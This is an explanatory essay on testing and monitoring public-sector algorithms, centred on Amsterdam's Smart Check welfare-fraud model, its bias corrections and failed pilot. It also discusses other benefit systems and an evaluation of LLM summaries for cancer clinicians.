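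The model scored applicants using 15 pieces of information, including their assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that shows how each piece of information affects the score.

A weaker part of the design was the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations that staff had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If investigators had been harsher on one group, the model could learn to be harsher on that group too.

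The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was "disproportionate".

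The arithmetic partly supports the council. Caseworkers were flagging about 7 per cent of people. If 3 per cent committed fraud, then even if caseworkers caught all of them, four of every seven people flagged would be innocent of fraud. The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people with debts if nobody corrects them.

More safeguards might not have persuaded the council. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly.

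### Correcting one bias

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was in effect a shadow test. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
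| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The last row suggests the opposite, because a flag was more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the second row, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It couldn't expect to equalise all four rows. The second and third rows imply that staff judged about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the others to be worth investigating. When groups differ like this, making an imperfect model fairer by one measure tends to make it less fair by another.

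The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, who more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to applications with real problems if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for sound applications. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents, whom the original model wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared relatively worse after the change.

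### The live pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives April to July.

The system flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Its biases had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

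The excess flags have a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, compared with perhaps 7 per cent of ordinary applicants. If half the cases are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Among ordinary applicants, those odds fall to

1.27 × 7 ÷ 93 ≈ 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9 per cent. So a person just over the threshold would be about ten times as likely to have a sound application as a faulty one. This assumes that the scores were accurate for the training cases and that only the mix of cases changed. On the same assumptions, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance of a problem.

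A higher threshold wouldn't explain the reversed bias and might not correct it. Some of the gap between women and men may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the men, even a fair model would produce a gap of that size about one time in eight. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, which is reason enough to stop if an office requires evidence of fairness before going further.

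The two journalistic accounts disagree on how the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the usual screening, which ruled out a direct comparison. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer was to check each application the model flagged. This may explain the disagreement, because such a check is a human review but not an independent screening of all 1,600 applications. The city therefore probably compared the model's results with caseworkers' earlier results on different applicants. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers would have allowed a more reliable comparison.

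The city went from reweighting to live use, but it could have repeated the shadow test on new applications first. Counting the flags would have revealed the threshold problem within weeks, and staff could have looked for new biases without putting anyone's payments at risk. Any correction needs a new test like this, because developers design corrections around faults they have already seen.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. Members of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model.

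### Two readings of Smart Check

Defenders of Smart Check say it shows that testing works. The city set out what it wanted the model to do, found that the model failed, and stopped after about 1,600 applications. Other governments have been less careful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

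Critics think the project should never have begun. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect. He also objected to judging people by the past behaviour of others. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said the council was informed of the project but not asked to vote on it. The city put the cost at roughly €535,000, which IJmker thought could have paid for staff to help people in person.

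Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes a broader case against such models in welfare, policing and migration. Amnesty argues that governments have no reliable record of who commits fraud, so they train models on substitutes such as honest mistakes. It also argues that past inequality affects the data in ways no technical correction can fully remove. Amnesty considers finding more offenders than random selection too easy a test, and thinks a government should have to show that the investigations produce the social benefit it promised.

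That last demand is a fair criticism of the pilot, which judged Smart Check on bias and on finding faulty applications. Success on both wouldn't have shown that fewer people fell into debt. Amnesty's claim that such models can't make accurate predictions is harder to accept as a general rule, because the German unemployment model did much better than chance, although predicting who will be out of work in order to offer them help is a different task from predicting who has broken a rule.

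The two readings are compatible. The tests stopped a model that didn't work, but they couldn't settle whether the city should score every applicant for suspicion. The city had spent years on the project before its elected council had a chance to discuss that question. De Zwart suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A model for that would make mistakes too, but people it flagged wrongly would get an unnecessary letter rather than be investigated.

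After ending the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called that "a bit like no decision". He has a point, although nothing in the pilot suggested that keeping the model would have been better for applicants. The city could correct its Algorithm Register entry, which was last changed in September 2025. The entry lists the model as out of use but still includes claims, written before the pilot, that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally.

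### Systems that ran for years

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had committed unemployment fraud, without first testing it in these ways. The state falsely accused 40,000 people, according to the Pulitzer Center. MiDAS accused people directly, whereas a Smart Check flag led to an investigation.

Errors on a large scale are cheap to find. If a fifth of a system's findings are false, the chance that a random check of 30 includes at least one false finding is

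1 − 0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.999,

and on average it will include six. An office needs thousands of cases to detect a small fall in quality, but it can discover a disaster in a few days.

The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. *AI Debris* (2026) cites a parliamentary inquiry's finding that the agency had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. The Pulitzer Center puts the number at nearly 35,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

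The other system was a simple set of rules that the education agency used from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to check for wrongly paid grants. It scored more than 350,000 students and contributed to indirect discrimination, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The audit organisation Algorithm Audit examined it in 2023, eleven years after the agency started using it.

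Mistakes are harder to correct when they are found late. Amsterdam could reopen every case from its pilot if necessary, but an agency with 350,000 cases has to trace people who have moved or changed their names. It may also have lost some records, as the British government fears it has for Carer's Allowance.

### Monitoring and suspension

The most informative check after launch is to pick cases at random and have a second caseworker decide them again without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. Suppose the benefits office does this for 50 cases a month, which takes about 500 hours a year, and resolves any disagreements. Its standard allows 350 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 3.5 per cent, so it should expect one or two errors in each month's sample. It will suspend the tool if it finds six or more.

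| True error rate | Chance of suspension in any month | Average time to suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.8% | More than 10 years |
| 5% | 4% | About 2 years |
| 10% | 38% | Under 3 months |
| 20% | 95% | About 1 month |

This rule catches a serious failure quickly and rarely suspends a sound tool, but it is slow to detect a modest rise in errors. The office can add another rule based on the past year's 600 decisions, where a 5 per cent error rate would produce about 30 errors instead of 21. It should also sample refusals more heavily than approvals if wrongful denials are its main concern.

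The office has to set these numbers before launch. It also needs enough staff who can still decide cases without the tool, or it won't be able to cope with a suspension.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, describes a related pilot planned after Smart Check ended. The pilot would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role. If investigators check only people who seem suspicious, they will find problems only among those people, and the results will appear to confirm their suspicions.

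**Outcomes by group.** Smart Check's reversal is a good reason to compare errors for every group the office can measure, not only the one it has corrected for. But more comparisons mean more false alarms. If the office applied an equally strict rule to ten separate groups, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. So it makes sense for an alarm in one group to lead first to a larger sample from that group, and to a suspension only if that sample confirms the problem. Some differences take a long time to appear. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a working public employment system, covers five years of decisions.

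An office may not know which groups its applicants belong to. For the Dutch student grants, the national statistics office supplied aggregate figures on students' origins, which let the auditors compare groups without identifying anyone. In a later test of a different method, software sorted students into clusters without using data on their origins and looked for the cluster with the most bias. It picked out students who were more often in vocational education and lived near their parents. An auditor can use such a cluster to decide where to look, but people still have to work out whether the difference is unfair.

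Complaints and appeals can reveal a fault quickly, though they can't measure how many decisions are wrong. If three people complain about fortnightly pay, the office should search for every applicant paid fortnightly. A lack of complaints is much less informative. Gemeente Amsterdam counted 301 complaints from 2021 to 2023 about how welfare staff had treated people, and from 2020 onwards only four had the word "discrimination" in their subject description. A woman whom caseworkers wrongly flag sees only her own case, so she can't tell that they flag women more often.

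**Model updates.** Simpson and colleagues found that a model's answers can change without an announced update. The office should ask the supplier for notice of changes and run the same few hundred test files every week. If the answers change, it should return to the shadow test and keep using the previous version if the supplier allows it.

### Summaries for cancer clinicians

A tool with less influence can have lighter checks. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an app where patients record their symptoms, medicines and mood between appointments, and a language model summarises these records for clinicians. The researchers work for Careology, the company behind the app, and tested the summaries before launching them. A hospital could use the same methods for monitoring after launch.

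Clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' in London volunteered to compare summaries with patients' records and rate them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy and completeness. Nineteen responded, and none gave a 1 or a 2 on any quality. Their comments were more useful than the ratings. Some summaries lacked medication details because the model didn't have access to them, and others didn't show which dates they covered.

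A second language model also scored 103 summaries and judged 23 of them less than fully faithful to the records. The researchers read all 23 and found real errors, including a chemotherapy appointment listed as upcoming when the patient had already attended it. They also read the summaries with low completeness scores and found that most had simply failed to repeat the patient's name in every sentence, as the instructions required. A hospital that monitored only the automated scores would have overestimated how much clinical information was missing.

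Ahmad and colleagues changed the instructions, displayed the source data beside each summary and planned another test with clinicians. After launch, a second model could score every summary, and clinicians could read the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. The hospital could suspend the summaries after a single dangerous error, such as a wrong dose, but allow more wrong dates before doing so. None of this would show whether the summaries change treatment. That is acceptable if clinicians use them as an overview and check the data before acting, but the hospital should find out whether they do.

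### When the role changes

Suppose the benefits office has tested a summariser and found it safe. A manager then asks for each summary to end with a "Suggested outcome". The office needs a new evaluation even though the model is the same, because the caseworkers in the earlier test had to reach their own conclusions.

Suppose the summaries omit a decisive fact in 200 of 10,000 cases a year, and that caseworkers decide these cases correctly if they open the file and wrongly if they don't. If they open 80 per cent of these files, the omissions cause 40 wrong decisions a year. If the suggested outcome makes them less careful and they open only 50 per cent, the omissions cause 100, even though the summaries are no worse. The suggestion can also be wrong when the summary is complete, a fault the original tests could not have found.

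The office can keep its earlier count of omitted facts if the text of the summaries hasn't changed, but asking the model for a suggestion may change which facts it selects. The suggestions need their own tests on past cases and in a shadow test, followed by a randomised trial in which only some caseworkers see them.

Less obvious changes can have the same effect, such as sending the summaries to a team that never sees the files, or no longer having a second person check refusals. The Algorithm Register entry describes Smart Check as advice to staff, but the city intended it to eventually replace the caseworker who did the first screening. Evidence that caseworkers use its advice well wouldn't have shown that the city could do the first screening without them.

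### The cost of waiting

Long testing also harms people. Suppose the benefits office has a tool that would cut wrong decisions from 400 to 250 a year. Each month of delay then leads to 12 or 13 errors that the tool would have prevented, and some people wait longer for their money.

The trouble is that the office doesn't know in advance whether it has a good tool. If caseworkers overrule the tool's recommendations more or less at random, it could lead to 940 errors a year instead of 400, or 45 more each month. Let *q* be the chance that this happens, and assume that the tool otherwise brings the full benefit. Launching a month early does more harm than good on average if

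45 × *q* > 12.5 × (1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above about 22 per cent. An office with no evidence about how its caseworkers will use the tool can't be confident that the risk is lower than that. As test results come in, the estimate may fall, and the case for more testing becomes weaker.

Staged use reduces the harm from both mistakes. Tests on past cases and shadow tests needn't delay applications, provided the office doesn't take caseworkers off the queue to run them. If the office then uses the tool on a random tenth of applications for three months, it affects about 250 people. In the bad outcome above, that means 13 or 14 extra wrong decisions, compared with 135 if the office had launched it for everyone. If the tool works well, some applicants benefit early, and the office can expand its use to a third of applications and then to all.

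This is only a partial answer, because most applicants still wait during the trial and 250 cases are too few to reveal a modest increase in errors. Giving the most urgent applications to the tool first would help those people sooner, but the office would lose the random comparison. The office could instead start with a tool that can only approve applications, so that eligible people with simple cases get their money sooner. It would need to check that caseworkers don't become stricter with the remaining cases.
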